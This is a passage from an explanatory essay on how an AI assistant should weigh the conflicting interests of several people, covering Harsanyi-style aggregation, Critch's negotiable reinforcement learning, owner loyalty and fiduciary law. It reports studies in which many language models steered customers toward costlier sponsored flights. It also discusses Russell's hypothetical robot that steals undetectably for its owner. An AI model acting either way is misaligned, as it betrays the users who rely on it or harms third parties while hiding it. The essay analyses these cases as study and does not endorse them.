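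Ana and Ben both prefer the plan to z only because they disagree about both the weather and who should get the slot. If they shared a single probability q of rain, the plan would be worth q to Ana and 1 − q to Ben. Ana would prefer it to z only if q were above 0.6, and Ben only if q were below 0.3. So whatever the true chance of rain, at least one of them can expect to do better with z, and both can if the chance is between 0.3 and 0.6.

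Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-modernising neighbour. Some people in the poorer country want the old way of life to end, and expect the bridge to end it by letting in foreign goods and people. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

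He argues that a decision-maker needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. People's beliefs and values can supply reasons, but in this example they conflict. The agreement therefore doesn't oblige the organisation either to build the bridge or to refuse. Nobody in the example is irrational, since each group reasons correctly from its own beliefs.

### Why no blend of beliefs works

Suppose the assistant has its own probability q of rain and its own utility W, and that it satisfies Pareto indifference. We can compare two offers. Under one, Ana gets the early slot if it rains, and all the slots lapse (e) if it stays dry. The other is a lottery with a 80% chance of x and a 20% chance of e, using a wheel whose odds everyone accepts. Ana is indifferent, because she thinks the chance of rain is 80%. Ben is indifferent because he gets nothing either way. The assistant must then be indifferent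 too, so

q·W(x) + (1 − q)·W(e) = 0.8·W(x) + 0.2·W(e).

This holds only if q is 0.8 or W(x) equals W(e). As we saw in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, W(x) − W(e) is Ana's weight. So the assistant must either share Ana's belief about the rain or give her a weight of zero. The same comparison with y in place of x shows that it must either share Ben's belief, with q at 0.2, or give him a weight of zero. It can't hold both beliefs, so it must give at least one patient a weight of zero.

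Strong Pareto requires both weights to be positive, so no assistant can satisfy it here. Under weak Pareto, the assistant must copy either Ana's beliefs and tastes entirely or Ben's. Mongin proves this in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* for any two people whose probabilities differ and whose utilities are neither rescalings nor mirror images of each other. For larger groups, he needs stronger conditions on how much people differ. His earlier paper, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), reached similar conclusions in Savage's framework, which doesn't use the wheel. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser found a related impossibility in 1979.

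As a possible solution, Mongin also considers letting the assistant's utility for an outcome depend on the weather. The assistant could then add Ana's expected utility, calculated from her beliefs, to Ben's, calculated from his. With equal weights, giving Ana the early slot would count for 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it is dry. This rule satisfies strong Pareto and ranks plans consistently. But Mongin objects that we can no longer tell the assistant's beliefs from its tastes, because the 0.8 could reflect a high probability of rain or a strong wish to help Ana when it rains. He therefore doesn't count this as a solution for a decision-maker that is supposed to have its own beliefs.

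### Averaging beliefs and tastes separately

A different response is to weaken the Pareto condition so that it ignores spurious agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each prefers to fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning, and they can't both be right. The usual Pareto condition would nevertheless require society to prefer the duel.

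Gilboa and colleagues apply Pareto indifference only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on, which includes the coin toss between x and y but not the rain plan. They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, and society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities.

The part about utilities is just Harsanyi's theorem applied to the options with agreed probabilities. The part about beliefs is more surprising, since the condition doesn't cover events that people disagree about. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. If one outcome follows when the event happens and another when it doesn't, everyone is indifferent to swapping the two outcomes. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also consider the event 50% likely. Gilboa and colleagues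 extend this result to all other events by assuming that people can divide events as finely as they like.

If the assistant averages the patients' beliefs equally, it puts the chance of rain at 50%. If it also weights their utilities equally, it scores the rain plan at 1 and z at 1.3, so it arranges z against both patients' wishes.

The theorem doesn't determine how much each person should count, and the weights on beliefs need not match the weights on utilities. An assistant could rely mostly on a meteorologist's forecast while giving Ana and Ben equal weight in everything else. Some weights can be zero or negative unless we add further conditions.

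Averaging also has its own problem, which Mongin illustrates with an urn. To put numbers on his example, suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew a white ball too. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%. If both say 10%, the average is 10%. But the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

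In this example, Ana and Ben would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. Averaging goes wrong because each answer contains information that the other person lacks. An assistant should therefore try to pool their information before averaging their beliefs.

### Weights that shift with the evidence

The AI researcher Andrew Critch instead kept the full Pareto condition and gave up the fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) considers two parties who are about to build or buy a machine that will act for both of them. They choose its policy, a rule for what it will do after every possible series of observations. Critch asks which policies are Pareto-optimal when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

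By the supporting-hyperplane result described earlier, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w1·(Ana's expected utility by her beliefs) + w2·(Ben's expected utility by his beliefs)

for some starting weights w1 and w2. This is the same kind of sum as in Mongin's way out. Suppose the policy leads to outcome A if it rains and to outcome B if it stays dry. We can then write the sum as

[0.8·w1·u1(A) + 0.2·w2·u2(A)] + [0.2·w1·u1(B) + 0.8·w2·u2(B)].

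The choice of A affects only the first bracket, so once it is raining, the machine should maximise that bracket. Ana's weight has become 0.8·w1 and Ben's 0.2·w2. If the starting weights were equal, Ana now counts four times as much as Ben.

| Weather | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Dry | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

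The assistant follows the rain plan, giving the early slot to Ana if it rains and to Ben if it is dry. In general, each person's weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to everything the assistant has observed, given the actions it took. If the patients made the same predictions for Tuesday, independently of Monday, a second rainy morning would raise the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's to 16 to 1, while a dry one would return it to 1 to 1. When people have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

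Ana and Ben both accept this in advance because each expects to gain from it. A fixed owner weight can't do as well for both of them. Whatever the weather, a weight between 0.5 and 1.75 leads to z, as before, and a higher or lower weight always gives the early slot to the same patient, so at least one of them expects less than the 0.8 that the plan offers. (At exactly 0.5 or 1.75 the assistant can break ties according to the weather, but one patient still expects less than 0.8.)

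Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare the rule to a bet. Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 might bet $100 on it, even if neither has any other use for the answer. Whoever holds the stakes then has to care about Jackson's birth year. Similarly, the assistant has to track whether it rains only because Ana and Ben disagree about it. Ana gets a larger share of the assistant's attention if it rains and a smaller share if it doesn't.

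The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The machine behaves as if a hidden coin toss had decided which of two worlds it is in. In one world Ana's forecast is correct and only her utility matters, and in the other the same is true of Ben. Rain raises the probability of Ana's world from 50% to 80%. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction. The weather is not evidence about whose interests matter, and only the agreement links the two.

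*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a simulated agent moving around a grid. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. The first principal was right. The agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second principal's beliefs gave those eight successes a probability of 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%, while the first principal's gave them 100%.

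When the researchers made the grid slippery instead, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and, under this rule, could never recover. The experiment is small and mainly confirms that the agent behaves as the theorem predicts, but it also shows how harsh the rule can be to someone who is too confident.

### Consent, honesty and the starting weights

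Critch's rule relies on the kind of agreement that Mongin calls spurious. The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider who is deciding, because Mongin has in mind an outside observer looking for reasons to prefer one option, while Critch's parties are choosing for themselves. People are generally free to make bets that an outsider thinks unwise. If Ana and Ben jointly own the assistant and both approve the rain plan, their consent is a reason to follow it, even though at least one of them is mistaken about the rain.

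This defence doesn't obviously cover strangers. Suppose the assistant belongs to Ana alone and Ben has never heard of it. On Monday it rains, and the assistant cuts Ben's weight to a quarter of hers because he had expected a dry morning. He never agreed to that bet, and his forecast has nothing to do with how badly he needs the slot. He might have agreed if asked, but that would have depended on the starting weights and on what he would get by refusing. Over time, the rule also moves weight towards people who predict well, who may just have had better access to information.

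Even willing parties may later regret the deal. Desai and colleagues simulated what the second principal, who was losing, expected at each step, and found that its expectations fell sharply once the agent turned towards goal 1. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets have been settled.

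The rule also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ben has seen a forecast that Ana hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. Another problem arises if the assistant knows more than either of them. If it has good evidence that the chance of rain is 45%, it knows that both patients can expect to do better with z, but the rule still requires it to follow the rain plan. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) makes this objection in general terms and concludes that we should try to bring people's probabilities together.

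One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome, and pointed out that they may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely. Another reviewer thought the rule might discourage cheating, because it rewards people whose stated beliefs fit the evidence.

The clinic example shows that a person can gain by misreporting her beliefs. Suppose Ana still believes that rain is 80% likely but tells the assistant 55%. If it rains, the weights are 0.55 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, and she gets the early slot as before. If it stays dry, they are 0.45 and 0.8. Ana's weight is now more than half of Ben's, so the assistant arranges z instead of giving him the early slot. Her expected utility rises from 0.8 to 0.92 by her real beliefs, while Ben's falls from 0.8 to 0.56 by his. Critch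 lists honest reporting among the problems that his theorem leaves open.

The theorem also leaves the starting weights open. As Critch points out, a machine that serves only one player is Pareto-optimal, though two nations would hardly agree to build it. With a starting owner weight of 3, the ratio in the clinic becomes 12 to 1 if it rains and 0.75 to 1 if it stays dry, so Ana gets the early slot in the rain and both patients get middling slots otherwise. Ben then expects 0.56, but if z is the outcome when they fail to agree, he can expect 0.7 by refusing, so he should turn the offer down. What each side can get without an agreement therefore limits the starting weights, but usually still leaves a range of them. It also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate how well they could do alone.

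### People who discount the future differently

People can also agree on the probabilities but differ in how much they care about later outcomes. Economists and AI researchers often describe this with a discount factor, a number that multiplies an outcome's value once for each step of delay. Pitis shows that different discount factors create much the same problem as different beliefs.

His example is a person who has two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. If we add up the two objectives with equal weights, the plans have these values:

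| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the person recalculates tomorrow with the same weights, the best plan is again to play first and work later. The person ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four.

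Pitis proves that this kind of problem is unavoidable if the weights never change. He assumes the VNM axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's choice match tomorrow's preferences. He also assumes that the rule covers all combinations of individual preferences and that everyone has some influence. The conflict resembles the one over the chance of rain. The assistant has to use Ana's discount factor in choices that matter only to her and Ben's in choices that matter only to him. If their discount factors differ, no single one fits both kinds of choice.

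The solution is again to let the weights change, this time by multiplying each by that person's discount factor at every step. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Starting work at once is then worth 2.70, compared with 2.68 for another day of play first, so the person sticks to the original plan.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, designers usually assume rewards are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current situation and action. Pitis's combined rewards can't be Markovian, because the value of playing depends on how much time has already passed under the plan. To account for this, a machine needs to store only one extra number for each person, rather than its whole history. That number records how far the person's weight has changed.

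These weights shift even if nothing surprising happens. If Ana's discount factor is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9, his weight relative to hers grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, and after ten steps it is about 357 times its original size. Ana accepts this at the start because she cares so little about what happens later. But at those later steps she may care a great deal about the present, and the assistant will give her preferences very little weight.

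Pitis sees this as a reason not to insist on full consistency, because otherwise the preferences people had at the start would govern everything that follows. He suggests letting the weights drift back towards people's current starting values. In a version of the example where the person slowly comes to value occasional play, fully consistent weights lead to one day of play and then work forever, which is worth 3.200 by the original preferences. With a slight drift, the person plays for a day, works for 50 days, and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.198 by the original preferences, which is only slightly less.

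## Extra weight for an assistant's owner

Suppose everyone agrees about the facts, Ana's and Ben's utilities are on a common scale, and the assistant belongs to Ana. Someone still has to choose how much extra weight it gives her, because the theorem doesn't settle whether the assistant should be loyal or impartial. Weak Pareto lets it ignore Ben altogether. Under strong Pareto, Ben's weight must be positive, but it can be a thousandth of Ana's or equal to hers.

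The researchers who brought the theorem into AI used it mainly to settle the form of a machine's objective. Critch and Russell (2017) observed that in Harsanyi's setting, deciding how far a machine should prioritise each person it serves comes down to choosing the weights. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, credited Harsanyi with the result that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a linear combination of utilities if people share the same beliefs about the future. This is closer to the supporting-hyperplane result, which concerns a single choice from one set of options. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still listed decisions that affect more than one person among the open research problems.

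According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers usually apply the theorem by treating the AI system as the social decision-maker and all humans as the individuals. The paper adds that Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, using the idea of an impartial observer.

### The case against pure loyalty

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that a machine that serves only its owner would be intolerable for everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage at length in a 2020 review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*. In Russell's example, Harriet owns a robot called Robbie and doesn't care about other people. Robbie might steal from online bank accounts to enrich her. Russell thinks that making Harriet liable would only lead Robbie to steal undetectably.

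Even if we could prevent Robbie from committing crimes, it would find many legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, such as cutting in line at the checkout. Humans mostly leave such loopholes alone, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't ingenious enough to find the loopholes. A very capable machine would find them, and if it gave other people no weight, those principles would not stop it from using them.

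Suppose Ana is liable for what her assistant does, and a theft from Ben would gain her 2. An assistant that ignores Ben will commit the theft unless Ana's expected penalty is at least 2. If half of all such thefts are discovered, a penalty of 4 is enough, but if the assistant can hide them so well that only one in twenty is discovered, the penalty has to be 40.

Russell's argument counts against very large owner weights, but it doesn't obviously support a weight of exactly 1. In his review, Hanson goes further, objecting that any extra weight for Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her. Suppose Ana is in a queue behind five people, and everyone needs two minutes at the till. If the assistant gets her to the front, she saves ten minutes and the other five lose two minutes each. If a minute matters equally to all of them, her gain equals their combined loss, and the break-even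 owner weight is 1. The same is true of stealing a euro from someone who needs it as much as she does.

Any owner weight above 1 therefore favours simple transfers to the owner, unless the assistant also counts side effects such as resentment and loss of trust. Equal weights don't rule out theft either. If a euro would do Ana more good than it would do Ben, an impartial assistant has a reason to take it from him and give it to her, and only the side effects count against doing so.

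Hanson is less worried than Russell about loyal machines, because he thinks Russell imagines that only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, Hanson expects the other robots to watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so that robot servants would cause no more trouble than clever human ones. This seems plausible for theft, but less so for legal conduct that takes a minute from each of thousands of people, since none of their robots would gain much by objecting and people without robots would have nobody to object for them.

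### Who would buy an impartial machine?

Russell doesn't want a perfectly impartial machine either. He imagines Harriet coming home hungry and asking Robbie, her robot, for dinner. Robbie answers that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and humanity would get no benefit from it. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, or that society may have to compensate her when Robbie helps others instead.

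It is hard to find one weight that solves this problem without bringing back the other. Suppose an hour of the assistant's work is worth 1 to Ana and 20 to someone in urgent need. The assistant stays with Ana only if her weight is above 20. But with that weight it would also take 19 from Ben to gain 1 for Ana. Pitis calls aggregation under Harsanyi's premises "context-free" because the same weights apply in every situation, so Ana's weight affects both whom the assistant helps and whom it is willing to harm.

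A commenter on Hanson's review suggests that harming someone, relative to the status quo, should count for more than failing to help them. Many people think this way about harm, but it violates Pareto indifference. Suppose Ben already has a middling slot, worth 0.7 to him, and the assistant counts any loss below that level more heavily than an equal gain above it. A coin toss that leaves him with either 0.4 or 1 is also worth 0.7 to Ben, and Ana is unaffected. Both patients are indifferent between the toss and the slot, but the assistant prefers the slot.

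Another option is to forbid certain acts outright and apply the owner weight only to the acts that remain. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) propose something like this in *AI loyalty*, in reply to an example of Russell's. A user has booked dinner with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and also with the secretary-general, who is flying in, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values and social etiquette, and so would consider other people because its user does. Users could set how much weight other people get, subject to a required minimum, and more advanced systems could learn the weight from the user's own decisions, within hard ethical limits.

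Setting a minimum weight for others also sets a maximum owner weight. If Ben must get at least half of Ana's weight, the owner weight can't exceed 2. An owner as indifferent as Harriet would choose the maximum, so the weight strangers get would depend on whoever sets that limit. Aguirre and colleagues concede that their arrangement doesn't restrain bad actors, who would use the assistant for their own ends, and they expect new laws and social norms to deal with them.

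### What loyalty means in law

The law already requires fiduciaries such as doctors, lawyers and trustees to put the interests of their patients, clients or beneficiaries first. Aguirre and colleagues think an AI system could be more loyal than any of them, because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. They also expect loyalty to make the assistant more useful, since people tell more to an adviser they trust.

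Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give a simple example of the duty. If you send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not charge you the full $10,000 and keep the difference. In the AI version, a shopping agent finds an item at both $425 and $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller.

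Examples like these give the assistant's maker a weight of zero when the assistant shops for Ana, but they leave open how to weigh Ana against Ben. Lange (2026) states the duty more broadly in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, where a fiduciary must not put its own interests or those of third parties above the beneficiary's. On this definition, an owner weight of 1 may be too low, because the assistant would sometimes sacrifice Ana's interests for Ben's. But the definition doesn't specify how high the weight may go. Riedl and Desai point out that an owner's authority never overrides the law, and they criticise computer scientists for neglecting the third parties whom agency law also protects.

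Lange places these duties on the developer, who controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at any time. If Ana and Ben both use assistants from the same developer, the developer owes loyalty to both and can't put each ahead of the other. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests drawing on the duty of impartiality, which the law imposes on fiduciaries who serve several people with conflicting interests. The legal analogy therefore supports extra weight for Ana if Ben is a stranger, but something closer to equal treatment if he is also the developer's client.

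### Special ties and political objections

Many people also believe in special obligations, duties to particular people because of a relationship or a promise. Parents, for example, owe their own children more than they owe other people's. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) builds a general theory of such ties and applies it to AI. On this theory, an agent should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with each person's wellbeing multiplied by their connectedness to the agent, a number between 0 and 1. Egoists give themselves 1 and everyone else 0, while utilitarians give everyone 1. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between, which would explain why a parent may save their own child from a fire instead of two strangers. If all three would lose equally, the child's weight must be more than twice a stranger's.

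Hendrycks wants an assistant to build a private history with particular people, so that protecting them becomes part of its own interest. He thinks it is dangerous for a powerful system to relate to everyone in the same generic way, because the system would lose nothing of itself by destroying any of them.

The weights in this theory can become extreme. Hendrycks measures connectedness by the information someone shares with the agent, and divides the credit for each piece among everyone who holds it. Suppose 10% of the assistant's information is history that only it and Ana hold, and the other 90% is general knowledge held by a million people and machines, including Ben. Ana's connectedness is then about 0.05 and Ben's about 0.0000009, so the owner weight is more than 50,000. Hendrycks offers the formula only as a starting point, but he also says that the running system should ordinarily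 be the most connected to its own pattern, which would make the assistant more loyal to itself than to Ana.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to impartial AI on political grounds. They argue that building a system to optimise humanity's combined preferences would go against the incentives of every developer who could realistically do it. Even developers with a social mission have to raise capital and obey the governments of the countries where they are based. The project would also concentrate enormous power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect it to end in "a tyranny of creator values" rather than the best result for everyone.

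A defender of equal weights can reply that this objection applies to a single central planner, and that an impartial assistant booking appointments for Ana doesn't plan anyone's economy. The reply is fair, but the concern about power remains. An impartial assistant needs a common scale to compare Ana's gains and losses with Ben's, and if a few companies supply most assistants, those companies choose the scale.

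Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer an assistant that mainly serves one person but avoids harming or endangering others. Its limits would be the social, legal and moral norms that the people affected have negotiated. They think people can agree on such norms more easily than on a single way to compare everyone's preferences.

### Two loyal assistants

Suppose Ben now has an assistant too, and each assistant can take an action that raises its owner's utility by 2 and lowers the other owner's by 3. For an assistant with an owner weight of w, the action changes the weighted sum by 2w − 3, so the assistant takes it if w is above 1.5. The table shows what happens if both assistants have an owner weight of 2.

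| What happens | Ana | Ben | Score for Ana's assistant | Score for Ben's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ana's assistant acts | 2 | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| Only Ben's assistant acts | −3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Both act | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

Ana's and Ben's assistants each raise their own score by 1 if they act, whatever the other does. So both act, and each owner loses 1. Each assistant ends up with a score of −3, but would have had 0 if neither had acted. If both had an owner weight of 1, neither would act, and both owners would be better off.

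The philosopher Derek Parfit described this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined parents who can each save either their own child from some harm or another parent's child from a greater one. If every parent puts their own child first, all the children suffer the greater harm. A morality that tells people to favour their own can therefore defeat itself, because everyone may follow it successfully and still do worse by its own standard. Parfit took this as a reason to revise such moralities.

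Loyal assistants can also avoid this outcome by making a deal. Both prefer the first row of the table to the last, so they will hold back if each can commit to doing so as long as the other does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between owners can lead to such conflicts, and hope that people will negotiate to avoid at least the worst of them, for example through minimum safety standards. A deal works only if each assistant can tell whether the other has kept its word, and it doesn't protect people who can't retaliate. If Ben has no assistant, he has nothing to offer in exchange, so Ana's assistant takes its 2 and Ben loses 3.

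### One set of weights for both

We can also apply Harsanyi's premises to the two assistants in this example together, by treating them as one decision-maker that ranks joint plans, such as "Ana's assistant acts and Ben's doesn't". If this joint ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and strong Pareto, a single weighted sum w1·a + w2·b represents it, where a and b are Ana's and Ben's utilities and both weights are positive. The best plan has Ana's assistant acting only if 2·w1 is at least 3·w2, and Ben's assistant acting only if 2·w2 is at least 3·w1. These conditions can't both hold, so the system never chooses the plan in the last row of the table, where both assistants act.

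If the two assistants use different weights, some pair of choices will leave both owners worse off. Suppose each gives its owner a weight of only 1.2. Neither would take the action in the table, but each would accept a loss of 11 for the other owner in exchange for a gain of 10 for its own, because 1.2 × 10 is 12. If both do so, both owners lose 1. Such a case exists for any owner weight above 1, though the gain and the loss have to be closer together when the weight is closer to 1. Two assistants that may face any trade of this kind can satisfy the premises together only if they use the same weights.

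The shared weights need not be equal, so both assistants could count Ana three times as much as Ben. Ana's assistant would then act and Ben's wouldn't, so Ana would gain 2 and Ben would lose 3. These weights satisfy every premise, though Ben would have little reason to buy an assistant like this. Equal weights follow if we also require the assistants to treat their owners alike. If each counts its own owner w times as much as the other person, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's is w for Ana's assistant and 1/w for Ben's, and these are the same only when w is 1.

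I think this is a better argument for equal weights than anything the theorem implies about a single assistant, but a defender of loyalty can resist it. Ana's assistant controls only its own action. If we hold the behaviour of Ben's assistant fixed, Ana and Ben disagree about whether Ana's assistant should act, so neither choice violates any Pareto condition. The argument works only if the assistants are jointly responsible for the result, which is easier to accept if one developer builds both than if two rivals do.

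### Loyalty for impartial reasons

Someone who accepts equal weights may still want each assistant to favour its owner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite philosophers' distinction between a standard of rightness, which determines what makes a result good, and a decision procedure, which people or machines follow when they choose. Equal weights could be the standard, and assistants could meet it best by following a procedure of loyalty to their owners.

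One reason is that an assistant knows its owner better than it knows anyone else. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1991 that, for the same reason, people who aim at the best overall results should often concentrate on their family and friends. Suppose an hour of the assistant's work has a 90% chance of success if it is for Ana, the owner, but only a 40% chance if it is for Ben, and success would be equally good for either of them. An assistant that weights them equally works for Ana. It would switch to Ben only if success were worth more than 2.25 times as much to him as to her. Someone who overlooked the difference in knowledge would think the assistant gave Ana 2.25 times as much weight as Ben.

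Another reason to give an owner extra weight is that it helps assistants coordinate. In 1988 the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed that special duties are mostly a way of assigning everyone's general duties to particular people. Suppose Ana and Ben each own an assistant and need an hour of help, a second hour would be useless to either, and the assistants can't communicate. If the assistants are impartial and each picks a person at random, they pick the same person half the time, so on average 1.5 people get help. If each assistant serves its own owner, both people get help. Russell similarly suggests that robots will have to coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once.

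The Somalia problem itself provides another reason. If people will buy only assistants with an owner weight of at least 2, selling those may be better by an impartial standard than selling none. But by the same standard, the best weight is the lowest that people will accept, and it is better to compensate owners if they would then accept a lower one.

These reasons don't apply in every case. Very unequal stakes can outweigh the difference in knowledge. If an hour is worth 20 to a stranger and 1 to Ana, a 40% chance of helping the stranger has an expected value of 8, while a 90% chance of helping Ana has an expected value of 0.9. The difference in knowledge may also disappear if Ana's assistant can ask Ben's assistant what Ben needs. And assigning each assistant to its owner leaves out people who don't have an assistant. Goodin saw this problem with refugees, and concluded that all states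 are responsible for people whom no state protects.

The argument from knowledge also applies only to helping. Ana's assistant may fail to help Ben because it doesn't know what he needs, but its ignorance doesn't reduce the harm it does him. Suppose an action would raise Ana's utility by 2 and lower Ben's by either 1 or 5, with equal probability. Ben's expected loss is still 3, so an assistant that weights them equally shouldn't take the action. At most, these reasons support an assistant that spends most of its time on its owner, not one that takes from others whenever the extra weight on its owner allows.

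### Owners who already care about others

An owner weight applies to the owner's utility, and that utility may already include concern for other people. Russell models this by splitting each person's utility into their own well-being and a caring factor multiplied by the other person's well-being. If a and b now stand for Ana's and Ben's well-being, and cA and cB for their caring factors, Ana's utility is a + cA·b and Ben's is b + cB·a. An assistant with an owner weight of w maximises

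w·(a + cA·b) + (b + cB·a) = (w + cB)·a + (1 + w·cA)·b.

Ben's well-being counts once through his own utility and again through Ana's. The table shows how much difference this can make.

| Ana's caring factor | Ben's caring factor | Owner weight | Weight on Ana's well-being | Weight on Ben's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |

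In the first row, Ana cares about Ben, so most of the extra weight on her utility passes on to him, and her well-being counts only 1.2 times as much as his. In the second row, the assistant counts both utilities equally, but Ben cares about Ana while she cares only about herself, so her well-being counts 1.5 times as much as his. Russell acknowledges that this may look grossly unfair. He answers that in this simple model, Ben would be at peace with the result and would resist any attempt to transfer resources from Ana to him. To make this less strange, Russell asks us to imagine that Ana is Ben's newborn daughter.

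In the last row, Ana enjoys Ben's misfortune, and the assistant will harm him even if she gets nothing else out of it. This happens whenever her owner weight is more than 1 divided by the size of her negative caring factor, which is 2 here. Strong Pareto doesn't prevent it, because both utilities still have positive weights.

Harsanyi wanted to leave out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Russell agrees about sadism but is more cautious about envy and pride, because they are common and may be linked to self-esteem, and because an assistant may be unable to tell someone who cares a lot about others but is also envious from someone who cares only a little.

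We could avoid double counting by applying the weights to well-being alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Harsanyi's theorem applies most intuitively to preferences about one's own welfare. But an assistant that ignores people's concern for each other can overrule all of them. Suppose Ana's caring factor for her child is 2, and she wants to give up 1.5 of her own well-being so that the child gains 1. Her full utility rises by 0.5, and the child, who cares only about itself, gains 1, so both prefer the sacrifice. An assistant that adds up their well-being with equal weights blocks it, because the total falls by 0.5. The assistant can satisfy strong Pareto for their actual preferences only if it gives the child's well-being more than twice the weight of Ana's.

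## The weights that language models apply in practice

Assistants built on large language models already make choices that help one person at another's expense. These models learn their behaviour from examples and feedback, and have no owner weight that we could look up. Researchers have to infer how the models treat conflicting interests by observing what they do.

### What choices can reveal

An assistant's choices reveal only Ana's weight multiplied by the size of her gain, so any estimate of an owner weight assumes a common scale for measuring people's gains.

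Language models may also answer the same question differently on different days. A common model of this inconsistency is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(k·U), where U is the option's expected utility and k measures how consistently the chooser picks the better option. Suppose an assistant with owner weight w can give the early slot to Ana, which is worth w, or to Ben, which is worth 1. The log odds that it picks Ana are k·(w − 1). If it picks her 88% of the time, w could be 3 with k at 1, or 2 with k at 2. To separate w from k, we have to vary Ana's and Ben's stakes independently and compare how strongly the assistant responds to each.

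Even this assumes that the assistant is trying to choose the better option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that when we infer people's preferences from their behaviour, we can't rule out that they are acting against those preferences, even if we favour simpler explanations. Similarly, an assistant that gives away Ana's slot may care about Ben, or it may be trying to help Ana and failing.

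### Sponsors and customers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, come closest to estimating weights. They tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel company that earns commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encourage the assistant to favour those airlines but don't require it to. When a customer asks for a flight, the assistant can recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that costs almost twice as much.

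Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This difference could mean that the models give rich customers less weight, or that they give everyone the same weight and assume a rich customer will hardly notice the extra cost.

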